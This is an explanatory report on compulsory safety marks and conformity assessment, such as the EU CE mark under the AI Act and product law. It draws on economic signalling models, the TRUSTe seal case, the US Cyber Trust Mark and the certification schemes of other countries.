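# Compulsory safety marks and certification for AI systems

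## What a safety mark is and who stands behind it

A safety mark is a sign on a product, or on its documents, stating that the product meets set requirements. Some marks are voluntary, and makers pay for them because buyers trust them. Others are compulsory, and anyone who sells the product without one breaks the law. The best-known compulsory mark in Europe is the letters "CE", which toys, drones, machinery, medical devices and many other goods must carry before they go on sale in the European Union (EU). The EU's 2024 AI Act extends this mark to some AI systems, and others have proposed similar marks or pre-release certificates. These schemes take their vocabulary and most of their procedures from product safety, so this section first explains how those procedures work for a simple product.

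### From the law to the shelf

Take a stuffed rabbit for toddlers. The law that governs it is the European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), or Toy Safety Directive, which covers products for play by children under 14. Many of its requirements are broad. One concerns choking: a toy for children under 36 months, and any part that comes off it, must have dimensions that prevent a child from swallowing or inhaling it. That fixes the result and leaves the practical questions open, such as how hard a toddler pulls on an ear. (A newer toy regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but according to the European Commission's *The Toy Safety Directive 2009/48/EC* it applies only from 1 August 2030, so the old directive still governs the rabbit.)

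The practical details are in a technical standard, which for the mechanical and physical properties of toys is EN 71-1. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Toy Safety*, from a session with manufacturers in Shenzhen, explains how the standard applies to soft toys. Any simple soft toy for holding and cuddling counts as a toy for children under three. A tester pulls on a seam with a force of 70 newtons, about the weight of seven kilograms, and then tries to push a 12-millimetre probe through it. The probe represents two small fingers reaching for the stuffing. If the probe goes in further than 6 millimetres, the toy fails. If an eye comes off during the tests, it must not fit inside the "small parts cylinder", a gauge that represents a young child's throat.

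Setting numbers like these takes judgement as well as measurement. At the Shenzhen session, manufacturers asked whether 45 newtons would be enough for soft toys, and complained that hand-finished toys in cheap fabric could not reach 70. The European Commission replied that some member states had incident data which, in their view, showed a real risk of choking on clumps of filling, but conceded that the size of the risk was uncertain. The requirement stayed at 70 newtons.

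A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, a maker who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Citation can come long after publication. The testing company SGS (2025) lists the toy flammability standard EN 71-2 as published in December 2020 and cited on 16 November 2021. During those eleven months, following the new text gave makers no presumption of conformity. A revised EN 71-1 came out in early 2026, and SGS could not give a date for its citation in *EN 71-1:2026 Published for Mechanical and Physical Toy Requirements* (2026).

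Once it has the standard, the maker begins conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The rabbit's maker first has to analyse the hazards, from chemicals and fire to hygiene and electricity. If harmonised standards cover all the relevant safety requirements and the maker has applied them in full, it may do the rest of the assessment itself; otherwise an outside body has to examine the toy. The maker then compiles a technical file and draws up a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the toy's compliance. It puts on the mark only after completing these steps, and must keep the file and the declaration for ten years.

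The rabbit can go on sale without any public official having seen it. Public authorities check products already on sale, which is called market surveillance. They can demand the technical file, normally with a deadline of 30 days. If the rabbit fails their evaluation, they can require its maker or importer to correct it, withdraw it from the shops or recall it from people's homes. An authority that has to impose such a measure itself must inform the Commission and the other member states, and indicate whether the fault lies in the toy or in the harmonised standard. If the standard's tests are poor, a toy can pass them all and still be dangerous.

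A compulsory mark does not by itself keep dangerous toys out of the shops. The Council of the EU's *Toy safety* records that toys were the second most notified products in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer goods in 2023. This ranking reflects what authorities found and reported, which depends partly on how hard they looked, so it can't be used to estimate the share of toys that are unsafe.

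### What the maker declares

The CE mark is a declaration by a product's manufacturer, the party with the most to gain from the sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the mark. Affixing it indicates that the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity with all the EU requirements that call for the mark. *CE marking*, the EU's official guidance for businesses, states that no central EU body grants permission to use it. The mark's credibility depends on the paperwork behind it and the penalties for misuse, which can be criminal in serious cases.

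The CE mark is not an award for quality either. A dull, badly designed toy rabbit gets the same mark as a lovely one if both meet the legal requirements. A maker may not put the mark on a product that no CE law covers. The mark alone also does not show that anyone independent has tested the product. *CE marking and Declaration of Conformity*, from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), makes this point by comparing the CE mark with two voluntary certification marks, Germany's GS mark and DGUV's own test mark. For either of those, an outside body tests the product and inspects its production. Such testing is the exception for products with a CE mark.

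The CE mark gives toys access to the EU market. EU countries must presume that a toy with the mark complies with the directive, and they may not obstruct the sale of toys that do comply. A toy rabbit that qualifies in Portugal can be sold in Finland without being tested again. The declaration covers the product as it was when the maker placed it on the EU market, and it may no longer hold if someone alters the product afterwards.

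### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

In a self-assessment, the maker alone carries out the conformity assessment. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both maker and buyer does it. Under EU product law that body is usually a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated for the task and reported ("notified") to the European Commission. The law tends to require one for riskier goods, such as medical devices and some machinery. The EU's guidance tells makers who use a notified body to print the body's four-digit number beside the CE letters.

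A successful third-party assessment normally ends in a certificate, which is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. A certificate is different from a mark, though people often confuse the two. If a notified body examines the rabbit, it issues a certificate that describes the toy and lists the tests, but the CE mark on the rabbit's label is still the maker's own declaration.

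A careless or dependent testing body is worth little, so EU law uses accreditation to check these bodies. Under the EU's 2008 regulation, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which evaluates whether a testing or certification body is competent for a specific activity, monitors it afterwards and can withdraw its accreditation. The accreditor must operate on a non-profit basis, and it may not own shares in the bodies it evaluates or sell the services they sell. Other countries' accreditors evaluate it in turn, so oversight ultimately depends on accreditors and governments monitoring one another.

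Even an accredited laboratory must be notified before it becomes a notified body. For toys, a national authority notifies the laboratory to the Commission and the other member states, which then have two weeks to object, or two months if the laboratory is not accredited. There is also a trade in official-looking documents outside this system. The European Union warns businesses about "voluntary certificates" from organisations that may have tested nothing or that work outside their legal competence. These certificates have no value for CE marking.

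It also matters what a certificate covers. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an expert group that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute helped set up, includes organisations and their personnel, systems and products among the things an independent body can certify. A product certificate for the rabbit shows a buyer that this design passed these tests. A certificate for a management process shows that the company has and follows certain procedures, such as those for assessing hazards or handling complaints. A person can also hold a certificate, as a restaurant worker does after training in food safety. None of these certificates can replace another, because a company with excellent procedures can still make a bad rabbit.

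With AI, there is a wide gap between certifying a process and certifying a product. The Certification Working Group found that early drafts of management standards for AI concentrated on how an organisation makes and carries out decisions, but gave no clear direction on their aim, which could as easily be efficiency or profit as safety. A developer could in principle hold a genuine management certificate even if no outsider had ever tested the AI system it sells.

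### Labels that only disclose

A safety mark applies to a product and is based on an assessment against requirements. It is easy to confuse with the labels that now appear on much AI output, which show where a picture or text came from. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required companies to mark and disclose deepfakes and other synthetic content that could pass for real, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. An unsafe image generator could still label all its pictures correctly, because the label doesn't mean that anyone has assessed the system that produced the content, or that the content is accurate or harmless.

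### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sets different duties for uses of AI according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels. The highest consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The second level is high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as surgical robots. These systems must meet the Act's requirements before sale, and they are the only class for which the Act demands the CE mark. The third level covers uses that carry only transparency duties, such as the content labels just described, and the fourth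 covers everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many systems. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment among its reasons.

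A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as text into more text. A system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to data. Under the AI Act, a system also has an "intended purpose" that its provider specifies. The provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses a system in the course of its work. The Act's definition of the CE mark refers to AI systems and does not mention models, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

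Suppose a small software company builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a large developer's general-purpose model. The small company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it will have to assess the tool and put the CE mark on it. The employer who buys the tool is the deployer. The large developer is subject to separate rules for models and does not apply a CE mark, although most of the tool's behaviour may come from its model.

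Toy makers are in a similar position, since the manufacturer of a CE-marked product is responsible for all of it, including components bought from suppliers. But a toy maker can send a fabric sample to a laboratory, while a company that rents access to someone else's model often cannot inspect it. The Certification Working Group noted in 2024 that AI certification lacked a well-developed scheme for determining which company in such a supply chain is responsible for what, or which one an auditor should approach to verify a given claim.

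## What a compulsory mark tells buyers and the public

An employer choosing a tool to sort job applications can compare prices and watch a demonstration, but it can't easily find out how often the tool rejects people who would have done the job well. The employer may never find out, because it never sees those people work. The vendor has probably run some tests and knows more. Economists have studied such gaps in knowledge between sellers and buyers for over fifty years, and their models help explain when a mark would be useful to the employer.

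### Why good products need a signal

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) takes used cars as its example. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

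Akerlof's example shows that trade can stop entirely when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose that cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of p/2. That car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same is true at every price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value each car more than its owner does.

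The damage therefore extends beyond the buyers of bad cars to the honest business that disappears, which Akerlof counted as part of the cost of dishonesty. A developer that spends a year testing its hiring tool is in the same position as the owner of a good car. If buyers can't distinguish the tool from an untested one, the developer can't charge more for it.

Akerlof listed several institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences, such as those for doctors and barbers. Guarantees and brands depend on buyers noticing a failure, so that they can claim a refund or shop elsewhere next time. A car owner eventually notices a fault, but an employer might not notice that a hiring tool is faulty. A licence does not depend on the buyer noticing failures, and a compulsory mark is the closest thing to a licence for a product.

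The model assumes that sellers know the quality of their goods, which fits AI badly. A small company that builds on someone else's AI model may know little more than its customers about how the system fails. An assessor then has to produce new information by testing the system, not just get the seller to disclose what it knows. The mark can be no more informative than those tests.

### When a signal separates good from bad

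A seller's claim that a product is good tells buyers little, because sellers of bad products can say the same. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that a signal is informative only if it costs worse sellers more than it costs better ones.

His example was education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Reaching a level of education y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education is left with 2 − y\*, which is less than the 1 they would get without it if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly,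 even though the education in this example makes nobody more productive.

A safety mark that requires only a fee and a completed questionnaire doesn't help buyers tell safe systems from unsafe ones, because the maker of an unsafe system can get it as easily as the maker of a safe one. The mark starts to distinguish them when the maker of an unsafe system has to fix the system before it can pass, or faces a real risk of a fine for a false declaration.

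A stricter threshold can also cost more without being more informative. In Spence's example, a threshold of 1.9 sorts the workers as well as one of 1.1, but it costs the productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. Productive workers may even be better off with no signal at all. If only a fifth of the workers are the less productive kind and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.8. With a threshold of 1.1, the productive workers keep 1.45 after the cost of the signal. Makers of safe AI systems could object to a mark on similar grounds in a field where most systems are already safe. But a bad hire in this model only lowers output, while an unsafe AI system can injure someone who took no part in the sale. Spence's calculation leaves out the value of keeping such a system off the market.

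### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier that knows the quality of every product may not want to publish what it knows. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

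Sellers will pay a lot for a certificate that reveals little because buyers are suspicious of sellers without one. When sellers decide whether to seek certification, a buyer who sees no certificate infers that the seller wants to conceal something, most likely low quality (Stahl and Strausz, 2017). Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, although certifiers who depend on sellers' fees have reasons to compete by being lenient too.

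### What changes when the mark is compulsory

Under a compulsory scheme, a missing mark means that the seller is either breaking the law or selling a product the law does not cover. It no longer shows that the seller chose to hide something. For example, a writing assistant sold in Europe without the CE mark may be legal because it is not a high-risk system, so the missing mark is not a warning.

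The mark can't rank the products that the law does cover. Every hiring tool lawfully on sale has it, so an employer can't use it to choose between a tool that barely passed and one that far exceeded the requirements. The mark only distinguishes these tools from those that didn't qualify for sale.

A hypothetical example shows how much a compulsory mark can tell buyers. Makers want to sell 100 AI systems for a high-risk use, of which 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. The assessor passes 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones, so 76 safe systems and 6 unsafe ones go on sale. The unsafe share falls from 20% to about 7%. If the assessor instead passed 90% of the unsafe systems, 18 of them would go on sale and the unsafe share would fall only to about 19%.

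| | No assessment | 30% of unsafe systems pass | 90% of unsafe systems pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems on sale | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Unsafe systems on sale | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| Unsafe share of systems on sale | 20% | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| Safe systems kept off the market | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe systems kept off the market | 0 | 14 | 2 |

The lax assessor blocks more safe systems than unsafe ones, but the mark looks identical in both cases, so a buyer who sees it can't tell whether the risk is 7% or 19%.

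The ratio of unsafe to safe systems among those that earn the mark equals the ratio before assessment, multiplied by the unsafe systems' pass rate divided by the safe systems' pass rate. Here that is 20/80 × 0.30/0.95, or about 8 unsafe systems for every 100 safe ones. If the two pass rates are equal, the ratio doesn't change and the mark carries no information about safety, however many applicants fail. For example, an assessor who rejected 12 of every 100 systems at random would look fairly strict, but 20% of the systems that passed would still be unsafe.

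The share of systems that are unsafe before assessment also matters. If half of the 100 systems were unsafe, the stricter assessor would still leave 24% of the systems on the market unsafe. A system with the same mark from the same assessor would then be more than three times as likely to be unsafe.

The example so far has treated the systems as fixed, but makers can improve them to avoid failing. If they repaired 10 of the 20 unsafe systems before submitting them, the unsafe share under the stricter assessor would be a little over 3%. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found a similar effect in a model of a market where buyers know very little. Having a certifier gave the seller more reason to supply good quality, though less than if buyers could see the quality themselves.

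Some of the people the mark is meant to protect don't buy AI tools. A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's sorting tool and will probably never see its documents, so the mark is of little use to her as a signal. She benefits only if the assessment keeps bad tools off the market or gets their makers to fix them. An employer with perfect information might still buy a cheap tool that treats her unfairly, because the harm falls on her. The best argument for making the mark compulsory is that informing buyers may not protect people like her.

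### The website trust seals

Buyers can't work out the pass rates from the mark alone. Someone has to test the marked products independently, which researchers rarely get the chance to do on a large scale. Edelman (2009) did this for websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*.

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. He judged them using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

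Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site would have had reason to trust it less if it had the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

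The seal was attractive to bad sites. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices, and some of its rules only repeated duties that sites already had under federal law or credit-card contracts. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. A dubious site could therefore get the seal about as easily as an honest one, and in that case Spence's model predicts that the seal won't distinguish between them. The dubious site also had more to gain, since visitors had learned to trust the logo from seeing it on well-known sites such as Microsoft's and eBay's. When a tester gave an email address to one certified site that offered "free" gifts, it led to 485 emails a week.

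If visitors had learned quickly, the seal would have become worthless and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman attributes its survival to users who are naive or learn slowly, which lets later members benefit from the good reputation of early ones. The historical membership lists fit this account. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006.

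TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings of an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The changes may well have improved some sites. But a rejection rate does not show that the assessor rejected the right applicants, as the random assessor above illustrates. A better defence is that the seal was about privacy policies, and TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman answered that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he was right, part of the failure was that visitors thought TRUSTe had checked more than it had.

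A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It was run by the Better Business Bureau and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and compliance with about three dozen privacy rules. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, but that is a small number of sites, and the advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

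In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC's complaint alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every seal-holder each year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers," the agency said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing.

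The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The case was about TRUSTe's broken promises to re-check sites, so the FTC did not have to show that the sites were unsafe. Its complaint neither confirms nor refutes Edelman's numbers.

If a mark is compulsory, every maker has to apply, so bad makers can't be over-represented among the applicants as they can be when it is voluntary. Lax assessment would still do harm by leaving the market nearly as unsafe as before while the public trusted it more. Some regulators have objected that AI certificates create false confidence.

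### Whom people accept as a certifier

People's trust in a mark also depends on who certifies the system. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, tested this with 404 people in the UK, representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read that one type of certifier would test AI systems against international standards, then rated their approval of that certifier from 1 to 7 for eight uses of AI, including allocating social housing, reading medical scans and pricing insurance.

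The government scored highest, at 4.79. Non-governmental organisations scored 4.47, commercial third parties 4.19 and companies declaring their own compliance 4.17. The government's lead was statistically significant over the two lowest, but not over non-governmental organisations. The preference for government over business was clear in health and public safety, but disappeared in finance and in social uses such as housing and pensions. The researchers picked the UK partly because trust in government was low there, so the result may understate the preference elsewhere. However, all four averages are close to the middle of the scale, and the largest gap is about 0.6 points.

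More strikingly, participants approved of self-declaration about as much as of commercial third-party certification. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not understand the difference, and may imagine that a company declaring its own compliance has something like an internal ethics board. The CE mark is normally the maker's own declaration under a law that public authorities enforce, so it has features of both the most and the least popular options in the experiment. Someone who mistakes it for government approval will trust it for the wrong reason. The questionnaire is also a weak guide to behaviour, because participants were not choosing or relying on a product.

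### Pass-or-fail marks and grades

A product can show buyers more than a compulsory mark. Singapore's cybersecurity label is graded, while the US Cyber Trust Mark, for internet-connected consumer devices, is pass-or-fail. A grade can help a buyer choose between two lawful products, which a compulsory pass-or-fail mark can't do.

Of the 82 systems that passed the stricter assessor, 76 are safe and 6 are unsafe. If further testing gives a top grade to 50 of the safe systems and 1 of the unsafe ones, a buyer who picks from the top grade faces a risk of about 2%. In the lower grade, 5 of the 31 systems are unsafe, or 16%, which is not much better than the market with no assessment. The overall share of unsafe systems hasn't changed, but a careful buyer can avoid most of the risk. Grades also give makers a reason to go beyond the minimum, which a pass-or-fail mark doesn't do.

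Grades help buyers only if the extra testing can distinguish better systems from worse ones. If it can't, the grades will look more precise than they are. People must also agree on what the grades measure. The Certification Working Group warned that without a consistent statement of what AI certification is for, purchasers could not compare certificates. One hiring tool might earn its top grade for accuracy and another for protecting applicants' data. Grades also don't protect job applicants if the employer buys a low-graded tool, so a grading scheme still needs a compulsory minimum standard.

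The Cyber Trust Mark shows how much work even a simple label takes. *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), a rule from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), made participation voluntary. In a supporting document, the FCC (2024) describes the design as a "single binary label" with further layers of information. Shoppers will be able to see at a glance whether a product has the label and look up more in a public registry of labelled products.

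Companies still had no products with the Cyber Trust Mark to sell in late 2026, more than three years after the programme was announced in July 2023. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the delays. The testing company UL, which was to be the programme's lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman had raised concerns about its ties to China. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named the ioXt Alliance as UL's replacement in April. FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty took charge of the rollout in October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that officials were still working through testing requirements and oversight.

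Wiley's alert also reports that the FCC declined to give participating companies a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for those that follow the rules. A company that puts the mark on an insecure device could therefore still be sued. This could make the mark more informative than TRUSTe's seal, because using it is riskier for makers of insecure devices than for makers of secure ones, as Spence's condition requires. TRUSTe, by contrast, told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all. The risk of a lawsuit may also deter some makers of secure devices, who can avoid it by not taking part.

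The FCC has not yet decided how long a label will last or who will check it afterwards. Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC asked for comments on renewing certifications, surveillance after sale and handling complaints, the duties that TRUSTe neglected, in a notice due for publication on 23 November.

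## How product-safety marks are awarded

US officials are still settling the testing, renewal and oversight of a single label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The European Parliament and Council addressed such questions for many products at once in *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template of definitions, duties and assessment procedures that lawmakers copy into the law for each kind of product. The Decision puts no duties on manufacturers directly, and lawmakers may depart from it if they can justify doing so, but Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025) counts 30 EU laws that follow it.

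### From requirements to modules

EU product laws call their broad requirements, such as the choking rule for the toy rabbit, "essential requirements". Details like the 70-newton pull are in a harmonised standard, so the standards body can change the test without lawmakers amending the law.

A maker can also ignore the standard. The Decision tells lawmakers to word essential requirements precisely enough to assess a product against them directly. A toy company with a new way of closing seams could run its own tests, but it would lose the presumption of conformity and have to show that its method meets the requirement. A member state that thinks a standard falls short of the law can object, and the Commission can then limit or end the presumption by restricting or withdrawing the standard's citation in the Official Journal.

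The Decision sets out procedures for conformity assessment, called modules. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, lists eight, lettered A to H. Each covers the product's design, its production or both, and specifies what the maker must do and how much an outside body is involved. Lawmakers decide which modules to allow for each kind of product. They must consider the product's type and risks, and avoid modules too burdensome for those risks. The maker then chooses among the allowed modules.

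### What happens under modules A, B, D and H

Module A, which *Decision No 768/2008/EC* calls "internal production control", is the self-assessment procedure already described for the rabbit. The maker must also ensure that production matches the technical file, but it doesn't submit the file to anyone, so the first independent person to read it may be an official investigating an accident.

Under module B, a notified body examines a "type", meaning a design that represents all the products the maker will build from it. The maker applies to one notified body, declares that it has not made the same application to another, and submits the technical file and usually one or more specimens. The body checks whether the maker has applied the harmonised standards correctly. Where the maker has used its own solution, the body must judge whether it meets the essential requirements, which takes more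 expertise than following a standard's test method. If the design passes, the body issues a type-examination certificate. The maker must report later changes that could affect compliance and get the body's additional approval for them.

Even a perfect specimen doesn't show that the factory will keep making good copies, so module B is always paired with a module that covers production. Under module C, the lightest of these, the manufacturer itself ensures and declares that its products match the approved type. Heavier modules involve an outsider, but finding rare defects by testing finished goods takes many tests. Suppose 1% of toy rabbits leave the factory with a weak seam. An inspector who tests 50 at random has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one defective rabbit, the inspector would need to test about 300.

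Module D addresses the problem by inspecting the factory. The maker submits the type-examination certificate and a description of its quality system, which covers how it controls production, inspects finished goods and keeps records. The notified body's auditors visit the premises and decide whether to approve the system. They return for periodic audits and may make unannounced visits. They may also test products, but most of their evidence is about procedures.

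Module H extends the quality system to design and drops the type examination. One approval can cover a range of products, which suits a company that often releases new models. However, a product may reach the market without anyone outside the company examining it closely. The French company PIP, for example, filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while a notified body was auditing its quality system. A variant called H1 adds an outside examination of each design, leading to a separate certificate.

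| Module | What the maker submits | Who examines it | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing, but it keeps a technical file | The maker | The maker's declaration of conformity |
| B | Technical file, usually with specimens | A notified body, which examines the design | Type-examination certificate |
| D | Description of the production quality system, plus the type-examination certificate | A notified body, which audits the factory | Approval of the production quality system, then the maker's declaration |
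| H | Description of the quality system for design and production, with a technical file for one model of each category | A notified body, which audits the company | Approval of the full quality system, then the maker's declaration |

A buyer can see very little of this on the product. A notified body's number appears beside the CE letters only if the body takes part in production control, as in modules D and H. If a toy's design passes module B and its maker then follows module C, the toy has only the CE letters, like a toy that no outsider has examined.

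### How risk decides the module

If the toy rabbit's maker can't rely fully on harmonised standards, it must use modules B and C instead of module A, and the certificate must be reviewed at least every five years. A notified body usually gets involved because there is no agreed test, which can happen with a fairly harmless toy.

In the EU, how a machine is assessed depends partly on how dangerous it is. The maker of an ordinary packaging machine may assess it alone, even if no standard exists. The Machinery Directive lists more dangerous kinds, such as circular saws for wood. Their makers may self-assess only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they have to choose between type examination and full quality assurance. The Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027, requires makers of a short list of products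 to use a notified body even if they follow every standard. The list includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

An artificial hip is in the highest risk class under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, so its maker can't self-assess. The usual route resembles H1. A notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical file for that hip, including clinical evidence from patients. It then audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The alternative is a type examination followed by outside checks on production. Following harmonised standards helps the maker show that the hip complies, but a notified body must still assess it.

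### The EU's revision of the framework

The European Commission has begun to revise this system. According to the law firm MAAK, it proposed a new regulation on standardisation on 6 October 2026. A separate act is to cover conformity assessment and market surveillance, but it had not appeared by that date, and the existing modules remain unchanged for now.

The Commission estimates that its proposal would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and let makers use interim documents to support conformity until the full standard is ready. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine it. Even four years is a long time for software, and whether a maker may assess its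 own product can depend on whether the standard is ready.

One remedy for missing standards is for the Commission to write "common specifications", technical rules that makers can follow instead. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a political deal of 9 June 2026 that would add this power to a range of product laws. The Commission would have to ask the standards bodies first, except as a last resort, and the power would lapse after 48 months. Industry groups had objected because they want to keep the system industry-led. ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, instead wants to replace harmonised standards with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission, whose experts could also assess standards against fundamental rights. The dispute is about who chooses requirements like the 70 newtons for seam strength, and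 it becomes harder when a standard has to define fair treatment.

The Commission also plans to make more use of the "digital product passport", an electronic record attached to a product. The passport becomes compulsory for certain batteries in February 2027. The consumer group BEUC (2026) expects the coming act to add mandatory information for conformity assessment to it. If that information included the module, a buyer could see which assessment procedure was used, which the letters CE do not show.

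Self-assessment also relies on later product checks, which are few. National authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, according to Ashton. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 in 2022, because parcel numbers had grown so fast. In spring 2025, authorities looked at toys and small electronics on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and that 84% were dangerous when tested in a laboratory. The operation targeted products at particular risk of non-compliance, so these percentages don't describe CE-marked goods in general, but they do suggest that a false declaration often goes unnoticed until someone tests the product. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a draft law on imports that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a market surveillance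 fee and centralise enforcement.

### American laboratories and their marks

The United States relies more on private laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, decides which of them count as "nationally recognized testing laboratories" and audits them. UL, founded in 1894 to test for fire hazards, is the best known, and its competitors include Intertek and CSA. A laboratory tests a product against a US safety standard, licenses the maker to use the laboratory's mark, and keeps inspecting the factory.

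OSHA requires approval by one of these laboratories for many products used at work, mostly electrical ones. The employer is responsible for complying, so OSHA can fine a company for using uncertified equipment even if another company made it. The maker can't replace the laboratory's certificate with its own declaration, as it often could in Europe.

No general federal law requires a home toaster to carry a UL mark. But shops, insurers and local officials who enforce electrical codes often insist on one, so makers find it hard to sell toasters without it. This pressure works best when the institutions applying it lose money if the product fails. An insurer pays for a kitchen fire, but it has less reason to care about a hiring tool that rejects good applicants.

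America regulates the toy rabbit more strictly than Europe does. A laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, must test it, and the maker or importer then issues a children's product certificate based on the results. American law does not require a safety mark on the toy. In Europe, the rabbit can carry a mark even if only its maker has tested it.

### China's compulsory certification

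China Compulsory Certification (CCC) began in 2002. It covers a government catalogue of products that includes household appliances, car parts and some toys, whether they are made in China or abroad. A maker applies to a government-designated certification body. A designated laboratory tests a sample, and inspectors normally visit the factory before the body issues a certificate. Follow-up inspections continue while the certificate is valid. A CE or UL mark does not exempt a foreign maker from these factory inspections.

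China has relaxed the scheme for some products. Since 2020, makers of certain lower-risk goods in the catalogue have declared conformity themselves. They still need test results, and for some goods the tests must come from a designated laboratory.

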